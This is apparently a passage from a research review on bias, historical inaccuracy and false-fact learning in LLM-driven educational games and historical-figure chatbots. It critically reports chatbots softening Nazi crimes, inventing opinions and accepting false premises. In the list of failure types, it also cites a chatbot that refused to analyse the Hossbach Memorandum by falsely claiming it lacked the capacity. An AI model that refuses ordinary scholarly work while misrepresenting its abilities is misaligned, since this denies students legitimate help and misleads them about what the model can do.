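When no disease is specified, models have produced a different imbalance. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked GPT-3.5 and a small GPT-4 model to play 250 British patients each. The GPT-4 model made 93% of its patients men, named 186 of them John and used only nine different full names across all 250. Neither model produced anyone under 25 or over 56. An estimate based on GPT-3.5's names found no Asian or Black patients, although these groups make up nearly 13% of the population. The census is an imperfect comparison because patients are older on average than the population, but that makes the absence of anyone over 56 even more surprising.

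The default patient also depends on the model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, found that the generated teaching cases had too many patients who were male, Han Chinese, highly educated and well paid. In the cases from Ernie, one of these models, 79% of the patients with high blood pressure were men, compared with 42% in national data.

In the triage game, a model given the diagnosis "malaria" may keep generating patients who recently arrived from Africa. Students could then learn to ask only patients like these about travel, although the game is meant to teach them to ask everyone with a fever.

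### What tests in games have found

The evidence so far comes from bedtime stories, very short fiction and written teaching cases. There are fewer tests in games, and none of those described next used a serious game.

*Journey of ChatGPT from Prompts to Stories in Games* (Taveekitworachai, Gursesli and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT leaned towards happy endings for story-driven games even when explicitly asked for neutral ones. *What Is Waiting for Us at the End?* (Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) found a similar preference in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. This is sameness rather than stereotyping, since it concerns no particular group of people, but it can still undermine a lesson. If the player never asks the feverish man about travel and he recovers anyway, the game has rewarded the mistake.

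A third test looked at gender in the party game Werewolf, where villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. In *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had the Chinese model GLM-3 play all seven roles in 96 games. They then swapped the stated genders of the other players and had the model decide again from the same point in the game. The Guard, who protects one player each night, chose the same person only 35% of the time, and the Seer, who checks one player's identity, did so 64% of the time. In one case the Guard picked someone partly because he was the only other man.

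Gender clearly entered the model's reasoning, but the percentages probably overstate its influence, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt by chance and the score includes these differences. The effect varied with the role and the decision, so no gender was consistently at a disadvantage.

*FAIRGAMER* (2025) comes closer to what a player would meet, testing whether an NPC's trading, cooperation and competition depend on nationality, class, race or age. *Large Language Models and Games* (2024) argues that a game master's prejudices are more harmful than an ordinary NPC's, because players see the game master as an authority. This is plausible, but no measurement supports it, and whether players absorb such stereotypes is a separate question.

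Games written by people are not balanced either. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 50 role-playing games in which male characters had nearly twice as much dialogue as female ones. So a generated story can be biased and still be no worse than the one it replaces. *Once Upon a Bias* has no human-written stories for comparison, so it cannot show whether generated stories are more biased.

### Testing with matched prompts

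Developers can use the same method on their own game. For the triage game, they would run many sessions that differ only in the patient's ethnicity and count how often the model portrays him as careless about his tablets. If the true rates are 60% and 20%, a hundred sessions per group will easily reveal the difference. Smaller differences need far more sessions, about 1,500 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points around a rate of 40%. A second model can play the sessions, as in Ma and colleagues' tests of script-keeping. Some sessions should repeat an identical prompt to show how much the answers vary by chance.

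*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) runs the test in reverse by putting a trait such as "over-emotional" into the request for a children's story and examining which gender the model gives the characters.

Published bias scores are a poor substitute for such tests. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite Lum and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between scores on standard bias tests, which use short answers, and bias in longer texts such as bedtime stories. People also need to read some of the results, because a recent GPT model agreed only weakly with the three human raters on the 50 story pairs they had compared (0.18 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect).

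An audit only locates a problem, though. The developers still have to change something and run the audit again.

### Explicit instructions

The simplest way to try to reduce stereotypes is to instruct the model in the prompt, but the results are mixed. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of research on generated teaching cases, describes one study in which having the model prompt itself changed the ethnic mix of patients, but the mix still did not match real figures. Another study suggested that explicit criteria for inclusivity may produce more diverse cases. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a wider review, concludes only that better prompts and debiasing algorithms "showed promise". A model may also ignore such instructions, as when ChatGPT wrote happy endings despite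 instructions.

An instruction like "make 40% of patients women" has another weakness in live generation. Each session usually starts afresh, so the model has no record of the patients it invented in other sessions. The game's ordinary program code can solve this by drawing the patient's age, sex and ethnicity from a table before play, in proportions the designers choose, and adding the result to the model's instructions. Docking and colleagues suggest showing the model the cases it has already written so that it varies the next one, but they did not test this.

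Specifying which characters appear does not control how the story portrays them. Every request in *Once Upon a Bias* specified the child's gender, but the vocabulary still shifted. Designers who want to stop the model from portraying some patients as careless must also decide why each patient missed their tablets, for instance by drawing the reason from a second table. With each such decision, designers do more of the writing they had hoped to leave to the model.

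Reducing repetition in plots requires different instructions. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind writing tool of the same name that first prompts its model to list well-known stories to avoid. The tool's more advanced versions ask for several ideas in turn, each different from the last, and then select the best. The developers found that this selection improved the stories but made the tool much slower. The delay matters less when stories are generated before play than when a player is waiting for a reply.

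### Altered stories

Another approach is to change the examples a model learns from. In *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, Chance, Yin and colleagues (2023) swapped the genders in 278 fairy tales, so that princes became princesses and vice versa. They retrained two older language models on these tales and tested how well the models answered questions about them. Without swapped tales in its training, one model scored 65.3 out of 100 on the original tales and 64.4 on a swapped version. After training on an equal mix of original and swapped tales, it scored 65.0 and 65.1. This nearly closed the gap, but the gap had been less than one point, and the test measured how well the models answered questions, not how they wrote stories.

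The method for story writing was simpler and involved no retraining. GPT-3.5 received either an original tale or its swapped version and wrote a new story inspired by it. One reader compared 30 pairs of these stories. Those inspired by the originals lost five points in total for stereotypes, while those inspired by the swapped tales lost none. The stories inspired by swapped tales also contained fewer contradictions, which contributed more to their higher overall score than the drop in stereotypes did. They were still repetitive, with characters called Lily, Luna, Fin and Pip recurring. One reader and 30 pairs provide only weak evidence, but a developer could easily test the method by including a few swapped tales in the model's instructions.

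Gender-swapped stories also need checking. When Chance and colleagues left the rewriting to GPT-3.5, it sometimes changed the plot to suit the new gender. In one story, the original hero went into battle, but the heroine who replaced him stayed out of the war.

### Gender-neutral characters

Developers who leave out gender to avoid stereotypes may still get many more male characters than female ones. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the beginning of a story about a talking animal of unspecified gender, such as a bear who talks about having to go to the river. The models made the animal male in 40.6% of the 23,800 continuations and female in 2.2%. In the other 57.2%, they wrote "it" or just repeated the animal's name. GPT-5.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, made 65.2% of its animals male.

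People had completed nearly the same sentence in an earlier survey, but only with the river as the destination. The fairest comparison therefore uses the models' river stories:

| Writer | Neutral | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
| Six models, river stories | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |

The models wrote about a fifth fewer male characters than people did, but almost four fifths fewer female characters. Among characters with a gender, 92% were male, compared with 75% in the survey.

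Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender as a precaution. They could not verify this, and their experiment does not compare a model before and after such training. In their results, a high share of characters were gender-neutral, but the rest were severely imbalanced. Making every character neutral would avoid that imbalance, but the game would then have no women or men, which would be a poor fit for a hospital setting or a history lesson. Finkley and colleagues recommend a more even mix of male, female, non-binary and unspecified characters, with each group counted separately in audits.

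### Review by the people portrayed

Counting can miss clichés that local readers would recognise at once. Rettberg and Wigers asked colleagues from various countries to read the stories set in countries they knew. They point out that the Norwegian stories portray fjords as outsiders know them from films and tourism, whereas a local newspaper would more likely connect them with ferries, bridges and fishing.

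Mirowski and colleagues consulted 42 expert writers in interviews and writing sessions while developing Fabula. Some objected to the assumption that one story structure suits every culture. Many Western guides, for example, build a plot around conflict, whereas Chinese, Japanese and Korean storytelling often uses a four-part form called kishōtenketsu. The developers acknowledged this limitation but left cultural adaptation to later work. Their main research questions concern the quality of the stories and the usefulness of the tool, not whether the writers' feedback reduced stereotypes.

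Reviewers read one story at a time, so they are good at spotting a false detail but often miss an average difference of half a word across stories. When a game generates stories live, they can read only a sample of sessions. It makes sense to combine their judgment with an audit, and to consult them while the designers can still change the script.

### Balanced casts and an unequal past

Suppose pupils play apprentices in a hospital in 1890, when nearly all doctors were men. If half the doctors in the game are women, the pupils learn something false about the period and may not understand why women had to campaign for entry to medical schools. Such a game would also smooth over injustice, which these models already tend to do, as Rettberg and Wigers's tidy village stories show.

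On the other hand, authors always choose whom to follow, so a story is not a random sample of its period. If every generated hospital has only male doctors, girls will see women only as nurses and patients in game after game. Finkley and colleagues quote the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who argues that visibility matters both to members of minorities and to people outside them. Appeals to accuracy can also defend an inaccurate picture. Wikipedia, a common source of training text, has more articles about men than their careers and achievements would justify, so a model may portray the past as even more male than it was.

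In practice, generated stories are often neither balanced nor accurate. Docking's models exaggerated real differences between groups, so correcting them towards the true figures would improve both balance and accuracy. When the two do conflict, designers can often choose an atypical main character and still show the conditions of the period accurately. The player could accompany one of the few women who practised medicine in 1890 and meet the colleagues who try to keep her out. Designers then have to make sure the story shows what held her back, because a model may otherwise leave it out. Shieh and colleagues found that generated stories tended to explain a character's disadvantage by personal shortcomings, such as poor language skills, rather than by how others treated them.

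This solution has limits in a game that re-enacts a vote in a parliament of that time, because every member has to be a man for the chamber to be accurate. Girls can play men, or the designers can give up that accuracy by adding women and explain the change in the debriefing.

Medical teachers face the same choice with present-day patients. In *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes*, a study of cases used in two US medical schools, Lee, Gilliland and colleagues (2022) point out that mentioning race without context may reinforce assumptions, while leaving it out may hide real inequality. Accurate proportions don't suit every learning goal either. If one patient in ten with a disease is a man, a student who sees ten cases drawn at random in that proportion has a 35% chance of meeting no man at all (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A game that teaches how common the disease is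 should keep the true proportions. If it teaches students to recognise the disease in anyone, it should include a higher proportion of men and tell the students so.

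## What goes wrong when students talk to generated historical figures?

An LLM can voice Gandhi or Agatha Christie in a history game, just as it voices the patient in the triage game. So far, students mostly meet generated historical figures in plain chatbots, which have no plot or goals. Nearly all the evidence comes from these chatbots or from tests of the models behind them.

When a model plays a real historical figure, the historical record takes the place of the authored script. Every detail the model invents becomes a claim about a real person's life, whereas the triage patient's invented worry about missing work does no harm because the patient is fictional. The model also has to invent most of its answers, since students ask about feelings, motives and opinions that no document records. A textbook author can write that historians don't know why someone acted as they did, but a character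 speaking in the first person can hardly be unsure of his own reasons, so the invented answer sounds like first-hand testimony.

When a chatbot invents a view for the person it imitates, it may be repeating the opinion most common in its training text. Klein (2023), a journalist who had covered Barack Obama's school policies for Education Week, interviewed a chatbot that imitated him. It correctly had him defend his choice of education secretary and oppose school vouchers, but it also had him call the introduction of the Common Core, a set of shared school standards, "botched". Obama had not expressed that view, but many people on the internet hold it, and the model had probably used it to fill a gap. Klein recognised the invention because of years of reporting on the subject, experience that pupils don't have.

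### A remorseful Himmler

In January 2023 the software engineer Sidhant Chadda released Historical Figures Chat, an app that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate more than 20,000 people. According to Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous*, the app was billed as educational and suitable for anyone over nine. Users soon began chatting with its imitations of the worst people in history.

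The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* quotes a chatbot app's version of Heinrich Himmler, who directed the Nazi genocide, as saying, "Unfortunately, my actions went much further than I intended." The real Himmler showed no such regret. In 1943 he told SS officers that the murder of the Jews was a glorious page in their history. Futurism reported that the app portrayed Andrew Jackson, a US president who owned almost 100 slaves, as a champion of racial equality.

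Zane Cooper, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who had taught history, asked the app's Henry Ford about his antisemitism. In one reply, the chatbot attributed Ford's reputation to "a few isolated incidents", although his newspaper had printed antisemitic articles for years. In another, which appears in The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis*, it said Ford deeply regretted those articles. This answer is harder to judge than Himmler's because the real Ford signed a public apology in 1927 while facing a libel suit. A history teacher would want pupils to ask whether he meant it, but the chatbot's answer gave them no reason to.

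Cooper remarked that all these figures seemed to have "hired the same PR consultants". This was probably due in part to a filter. Chadda said, in remarks that NDTV repeated, that the app discarded any output it detected as racist, sexist or hateful, so it could never show a true-to-life Himmler. The filter alone doesn't explain the remorse, because blocking a reply doesn't produce an apology. The model must also have tended towards mild and agreeable answers, much like the one that generated Rettberg and Wigers's tidy village stories.

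The app also made more obvious mistakes. When Cooper asked Fred Trump, Donald Trump's father, about playing beer pong with Senator Joe McCarthy, the app accepted the false premise and described the occasion in detail. The same problem lets a player in a game claim a key he never had. Each conversation opened with a warning that it might be inaccurate, but a nine-year-old can't tell from such a warning which sentences to distrust.

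### Anne Frank and the question of blame

GPT-3 is long out of date, but softened answers appeared again two years later on a newer platform built for schools. SchoolAI, a company in Utah, offers chatbots that teachers can adapt and monitor, and in January 2025 its featured collection included one of Anne Frank. The Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried it and found that it avoided holding the Nazis responsible for her death. *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*, by Wilkins, quotes a reply that urged him to learn from the past "instead of focusing on blame". Schönemann called the chatbot "a kind of grave-robbing" and wrote that it "violates every premise of Holocaust-education".

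SchoolAI gave its own explanation in *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025). The chatbot's instructions were to keep replies short, stay in character and focus on the lesson's theme. If a user asked "Who killed you?", it could answer "I died of illness in a concentration camp" and then turn to building a better future in the next sentence.

Frank did die of an illness, typhus, in Bergen-Belsen, so a program that checked the statement against an encyclopedia would let it pass. But the answer omits that the Nazis deported her to the camps because she was Jewish. The repentant Himmler also softened history, but through a fabrication that a reader could catch by checking a biography. Developers can reduce wrong dates and invented beer games by giving the model better sources. To prevent omissions, somebody has to decide in advance what an answer about the Holocaust must contain. Brevity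 only partly explains the omission in SchoolAI's reply, which was short but still included a sentence about a better future.

SchoolAI reviewed its instructions and reported finding nothing that directly minimised historical events. It then instructed all its historical chatbots to address hard questions directly and to add context, even if this meant stepping out of character. In the company's example, the Anne Frank chatbot mentions the years in hiding, the deportation and Bergen-Belsen, then adds a bracketed note that the Nazi regime orchestrated the Holocaust.

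This is much better, but only the note mentions the perpetrators. The character herself still doesn't say who arrested, deported or killed her. She also ends on her belief in the goodness of people. The real Frank wrote her famous sentence about this in July 1944, a few weeks before her arrest, and nobody knows whether she still believed it in Bergen-Belsen. The chatbot has her express the belief after her death, and so attributes to her an opinion about her own murder.

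The company also consulted history teachers who used the chatbots. The teachers found them "mostly accurate", reported that students loved them, and asked for more detail and direct citations. SchoolAI promised content warnings, an advisory board and guidelines for figures connected with atrocities. Its account includes no data on how often the chatbots evaded such questions before or after the change, so the only public evidence that the change worked is one improved example.

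### Characters who know too much

A Himmler who condemns his own crimes is partly an anachronism, a portrayal of the past that includes later knowledge, language or attitudes. Most of a model's training text comes from recent decades, and *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares such a model to "a time-traveler who knows too much". Developers can try to prevent anachronisms by instructing the model, retraining it on old texts, or building a new model without any modern text.

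Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tried all three in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, using English books from 1905 to 1914. First they gave GPT-4o a passage, told it the year and asked it to continue in the same style. Given a 1913 passage about using cold light in photography, GPT-4o wrote that cold light had "revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and went on to wildlife photography.

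A separate program, trained to estimate when a text was written, then dated the continuations. The researchers compared its estimates with those for genuine passages, using a measure that is zero when two sets of dates have the same distribution. GPT-4o scored 0.310, and the dates estimated for its continuations clustered in the twenty-first century. Showing it 20 examples of period prose instead of one did not help, with a score of 0.350.

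Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, worked far better. After about 2,000 examples from the period, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002. But a program that dates prose may respond mainly to vocabulary, so the researchers also asked people. They chose 250 passages on subjects that readers now understand differently. One entry, for instance, covered beriberi, which doctors at the time often blamed on a fungus and now know to be a vitamin deficiency. Experts saw four answers to each question, one genuine and three from models, and had to pick the genuine one. They chose:

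- the period text in 56% of cases
- a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini in 30%
- GPT-4o in 10%
- the ordinary GPT-4o-mini in 4%.

If the fine-tuned model had been a perfect imitation, experts would have picked it as often as the real thing.

The third method produced GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Its style was right (0.006), but its arguments were poor. Given the passage about cold light, it began discussing the temperature of photographic plates. Underwood and his co-authors considered this the only method guaranteed to exclude anachronism, but *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that later knowledge still leaked into such a model despite extensive filtering, in some cases through traces in the metadata of the old texts.

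Models have improved greatly since then. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some questions require facts or inferences. Others require a passage or line of dialogue that fits a given setting, and another model compares the answer with genuine text and with weaker imitations. On the second kind, genuine answers average 90 points.

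| Model | Facts and inference | Writing to fit the period | Average error in apparent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 26.0 | 79 years too modern |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.9 | 44.0 | 28 years too modern |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 71.7 | 7 years too modern |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 | 4 years too modern |
| Talkie-1930 (read only pre-1930 text) | 22.6 | 32.9 | 13 years too modern |

The leading models can match the style of the right decade from a short description of the setting, and they do it better than a model trained on no modern text. The finding that prompting cannot produce period style is therefore out of date. The remaining weakness is exaggeration. Characters in nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women are excessively pious. A pupil may find such a caricature more convincing than an accurate portrayal because it matches what they have seen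 in films.

The test covers types of writer, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, rather than named people, so even a perfect score would not mean that a model could speak for Gandhi. Details can also fit their period and still be invented. In *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026) had models play a warrior and a blacksmith in Iron Age Spain. The models added details to the story without anachronisms, but those details are not evidence of what an Iron Age blacksmith actually said.

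Two further problems would remain even with a flawless model. First, a character from 1914 has no natural way to talk to a pupil from 2026. In the 2025 experiments, up to 20% of the prompted answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which reveal later knowledge even as the character denies having it. Second, period attitudes are often offensive. The experts who judged those answers had to ask themselves, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Teachers face the same question, and will usually want less ethnocentrism than would be historically accurate. They would therefore defend some softening, provided that pupils know about it.

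### Errors that only an expert would notice

Subtle errors are more likely to go unnoticed in a classroom than blatant ones, such as an app that makes Himmler apologise. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026), a historian who teaches at the University of Leeds, describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book from 1938. ChatGPT named Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer wrote it. After Waddington corrected this, ChatGPT cited a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, and the mention turned out to be real. In a later session, it said Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it linked to a "scholarly resource" that was a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to the publisher as a martyr.

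All four answers, including the correct one, sounded equally confident. A student could have come away with the wrong author and a link to neo-Nazi propaganda, and without the diary entry. In Waddington's words, "The failures are visible only to the people who least need the tool." The authorship error also fits Kalai and colleagues' account of rare facts, since Streicher is far better known than Hiemer and a model that guesses will tend towards the famous name.

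From sessions with seven chatbots, Waddington distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Structural absence is missing content that the answer gives no sign of. Four leading models explained good forest management without mentioning Indigenous practices.
- Governed suppression is a refusal that looks like an inability. One chatbot claimed it lacked the capacity to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a Nuremberg exhibit that undergraduates have studied for decades.
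- Representational distortion gets existing material wrong. A chatbot described the figures on an antisemitic election poster as idealised "Aryans", when they were caricatures of Jewish politicians.
- Epistemic instability covers invented or shifting accounts. Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to the British military writer Liddell Hart and made up a context to match.

Anne Frank's original answer about her death is a structural absence in this sense. Waddington used general chatbots and could follow a link or look up a diary entry. A pupil talking to a character in 1944 has even less to check, because the character can't cite a modern edition of her own diary without leaving the role. The examples come from one expert's sessions and don't show how often a typical student would meet such errors. Waddington doesn't reject the technology, which also led to Japanese foreign ministry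 records Waddington hadn't known about.

### What students gain

Teachers who use these chatbots mostly do so to motivate students. In *Can AI Make History Class More Fun for Students?* (Klein, 2025), Heather Brown, an elementary school teacher in Illinois, said she had hated history at school and didn't want her pupils to feel the same. Her pupils dress up as historical people for a pretend wax museum, and a Magic School AI chatbot now helps them choose a person, answers questions in that person's voice and suggests what to research next. When Brown asked its Agatha Christie about Marvel films, it sensibly declined because it had to stay within Christie's lifetime. But it gave her dates as "1890-1976", and the real Christie could not have known the year of her death.

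The best-documented attempt to go beyond motivation is *Conversations for Learning* (2025), by Shanghvi, Thakare and colleagues. They built chatbots of Gandhi, Einstein, Benjamin Franklin, Leonardo da Vinci and the ancient Indian thinker Chanakya, and used RAG to ground the answers in selected documents. Fifty-two pupils in grades 6 to 8 received reading material a week in advance, then questioned one figure in each of five supervised lessons. The system recorded every conversation.

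The analysis follows a single pupil. The pupil asked the Franklin chatbot about Franklin's books and inventions, then about his views on slavery and his advice for the young. The pupil also asked the Einstein chatbot whether someone could misuse relativity. The chatbots' replies often included a question, such as which of their own family's values the pupil cherished. Shanghvi and colleagues conclude that the format can support curiosity, perspective-taking and critical thinking.

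Those are thoughtful questions, but there is little evidence that the chatbot prompted them. One pupil's questions can't represent those of all 52, and a pupil who had done the reading might have asked a teacher the same things. The study also did not measure historical empathy, the ability to understand how people in the past saw their own situation. Shanghvi and colleagues rely on earlier work for that, including a 2021 chatbot by Petousi and colleagues that prompted high-school students to discuss the past in groups. In that project, the students' discussion with one another may have mattered more than the chatbot.

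Feeling close to a historical character can even interfere with learning. In *Mirroring the Past* (2026), 36 learners watched recorded history videos, some of them with an AI-generated presenter who had the learner's own features and voice. With this presenter, learners felt more absorbed and more closely related to the presenter, but they scored lower on the quiz afterwards. Interviews suggested that the strange likeness distracted them from the history. Because the presenter could not converse, the result may not apply to conversations with generated figures, but it is a reason not to treat engagement as a sign of learning.

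Chatbots can also bring disagreement into a lesson. The historian Ekaterina Babintseva objected in an interview with Popular Science that chatbots hide their sources and reduce many histories to one narrative. The Digital Orientalist's *Voices from the Past* (2025) describes how students at Lingnan University in Hong Kong could ask Sun Yat-sen about his political principles and debate the 1911 Revolution with a sceptical Gu Hongming. This partly meets her objection, but if one model writes both characters, they may still share its assumptions, as Cooper's ghosts did.

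### Accurate words that nobody said

Much of this dispute is about quality, and better models and sources will narrow it. But Schönemann also objected that the chatbot abused Frank's memory and writings for other people's enjoyment, and a more accurate imitation would still do that. A more convincing one might be worse, because students would find it harder to remember that she never said those things.

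Grounding a character in retrieved documents doesn't remove this difficulty, as Shanghvi and colleagues' generated Gandhi shows. Its answer to a question about why he fought for freedom began, "Ah, my young friend! The fight for freedom is a journey". The documents can make the facts that follow correct, but the model wrote the sentence, and a pupil might quote it in an essay as Gandhi's.

SchoolAI accepts that it is fair to ask whether software should imitate real people. It responds that teachers lead the discussion and can make sure students know it is role-play, and that personal engagement helps learning. Its *Historic Figure Chatbot* is meant only for "deceased, historically significant individuals", who can't object to being imitated.

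Novelists, playwrights and museum actors have invented words for dead people for centuries, and objecting to all such invention would rule out a good deal of history teaching. Their words, however, have an author who can explain the choices, and a critic can read the whole text. When dialogue is generated live, thirty pupils may meet thirty different Anne Franks, and no one has chosen what any of them says. A designer who writes or approves every line before play is much closer to a playwright. The remaining objection to inventing a person's words is strong for Anne Frank, a murdered girl who left a diary, but weak for Franklin, a public man who left volumes of his own opinions.

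Designers can also avoid the first-person voice. Some earlier museum and classroom chatbots answered only with archival text. Shanghvi and colleagues regard this as a limitation, but it addresses the complaint about invented words. An invented companion, such as a neighbour of the real person, avoids impersonation but still needs accurate facts. A narrator who talks about Anne Frank in the third person could quote her diary, give the date of the entry and admit that nobody knows what she thought in the camp. But pupils would lose the feeling of talking to a historical figure, which Brown's pupils and many others enjoy most.

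## Do players learn the errors and stereotypes they meet in a story?

A student may forget the triage mentor's remark about touch before the game ends, or may still believe it years later on a ward. Researchers could find out directly by planting known errors in an LLM-driven game, giving some players a version without them, and testing everyone afterwards. A search of recent preprints found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who read printed stories, talked to misleading chatbots or studied with tutors that made mistakes.

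One project with children shows that such an experiment would be feasible. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students configured their own chatbots, and a separate model graded each configuration for clarity, specific constraints and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but materially wrong, and nothing on the screen revealed this. Students with weaker designs therefore met more errors. That suits a lesson about writing instructions, but it makes the effect of the errors hard to separate from differences between the students, so a game experiment would need to assign the errors at random.

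### False facts in fiction

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories that made claims about the real world, true in one version and false in another. For example, a character might sail across the largest ocean in the world, named as either the Pacific or the Atlantic. On a general knowledge test soon afterwards, readers of the true version gave more right answers and readers of the false version gave more wrong ones. Reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect. Readers knew they were using the stories, but they also became more likely to think they had already known the claims, which leaves little reason to look them up. This happened even with false claims that people rarely come up with unprompted.

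In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) used claims that matter more in everyday life. They had 28 American students read a 19-page story whose characters discussed 16 topics, half of them accurately and half inaccurately. One false claim, that mental illness is contagious, closely resembles the mentor's mistake about malaria. Other students had already picked the correct version of these claims about 92% of the time, so most readers should have known the correct versions. After seven and a half minutes of puzzles, the readers judged whether short statements were true in everyday life. A second group of 28 read a detective story that mentioned none of the topics, and a third read the original story and corrected in pencil anything they thought was wrong.

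| What the story contained | Wrong judgments after only reading | Wrong judgments after correcting the text |
|---|---|---|
| The true claim | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| The false claim | 29.4% | 18.5% |
| Neither | 14.5% | not tested |

Reading a false claim doubled the rate of wrong judgments, an increase of 15 percentage points. With about eight false claims in the story, each student made roughly one extra mistake on average (8 × 0.15 = 1.2). The true claims made no difference, probably because the students already knew them. Pupils new to a subject have more to gain from true content, as Marsh and colleagues' readers did, so a mostly accurate story may still teach them far more truth than error.

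Readers can pick up errors from a story even when they already know the correct answer. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) asked people general knowledge questions and, two weeks later, had them read stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". Readers later repeated the errors even on questions they had first answered correctly and with the highest confidence. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

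*Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* found that studying the correct answers shortly before reading helps readers avoid picking up errors, but recalling them does not. A teacher could therefore go over the main facts just before the class plays, though this would only help with errors about the facts the teacher covered.

In the master's thesis *Facts from Fiction*, Houts (2021) found that readers repeated plausible errors from stories more often than absurd ones. The study compared stories that named Jupiter as the largest planet with stories that named Saturn, a plausible mistake, or Pluto, an absurd one. Language models also tend to produce plausible errors. Houts had some narrators make two absurd claims earlier in the story, such as that the Pilgrims sailed on the Titanic. This did not protect readers against a later false claim, but it made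 them learn less from a later true one. If this carries over to games, a few silly errors won't make players more wary of subtle ones and may make them learn less of the correct content. Earlier work that Houts cites suggests that readers take fewer errors from fantastic stories, with dragons or witches, than from realistic ones, so players may pick up more errors from a realistic game, such as one set in a hospital.

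Results for children depend on whether a study tests what they repeat or what they believe. Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, read stories aloud to children in their first years of school. Children of all ages answered more questions correctly after hearing the right fact, but only the older ones later repeated the errors. However, Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020) describes an experiment in which five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults were all more likely to believe a statement they had heard before. A young child who doesn't repeat an error from a story may therefore still find it more believable the next time it comes up.

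### Warnings and corrections

A disclaimer at the start of a story does not seem to help. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned students that the stories might contain errors, but students relied on the errors just as much as they did without a warning. The researchers then tried easier stories, written for 12-year-olds, to leave readers more attention for checking, but this made no difference. Readers took in fewer errors only when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, and they still took in some. Rapp and colleagues add that pointing out the possible errors to readers has sometimes made them rely on the errors more.

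Warnings work better for memories of witnessed events. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* cites many experiments in which people witnessed an event, received misleading information about it and then made fewer mistakes if someone warned them. A witness can check the information against their own memory of the event, but a reader of fiction has to check the story against general knowledge, and readers don't seem to do this unless something keeps reminding them.

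The two types of hallucination may also differ in this way. If the triage patient denies a trip that the player read about in his file, a warning might prompt the player to think back to the file. A warning is less likely to help with the mentor's factual error about malaria, because nothing in the game contradicts what the mentor said.

Of the measures tested in Rapp and colleagues' first experiments, correcting the text worked best. It reduced the difference between false and true claims from 15 percentage points to 4, although the comparison between the two groups was not statistically clear in every analysis. The students changed about half of the false claims. They later misjudged 11% of the claims they had corrected and 26% of those they had missed, the latter close to the rate for students who had only read the story. Part of this gap may reflect prior knowledge, since people tend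 to correct what they are surest about. Pupils playing a game to learn about malaria would miss more errors than university students who already know that seat belts save lives.

### Does it matter that the story is fiction?

The experiments on false facts suggest that players may not discount what they hear in a game just because they know it is made up, since the readers in those experiments knew they were reading fiction. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) told some of their 1,742 participants that a short story was based on true events and others that it was fictional. The label made no difference to how they read, but the experiment did not test what they believed afterwards.

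In at least one case, fiction had less effect on broader opinions. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed people an episode of *The X-Files* featuring secret elites, concealed aliens and government assassinations. In the first study, 37 people answered questions about conspiracies after watching the episode and 41 answered them before. Those who had already watched it did not believe in conspiracies more than the others, and a second study with 166 people gave the same result. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that the episode did not increase belief in conspiracies.

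However, Nera and colleagues also cite an experiment in which one episode of *Law and Order* increased support for the death penalty, while a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not change opinions. The researchers suggested that people had already heard too much about gay marriage for a single film to sway them. Readers may accept facts from a story more easily than opinions because a passing remark about an ocean or a disease gives them no reason to argue.

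*Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015) tested whether a gripping story leaves its audience too absorbed to think critically. The researchers placed the same kind of false facts in either a coherent story or a list of unconnected sentences. Readers found the story more engaging but picked up more errors from the list, apparently because a story draws attention to the plot and away from incidental details. When the researchers made readers fill in missing letters, which forces attention onto individual words, readers learned more errors from the story.

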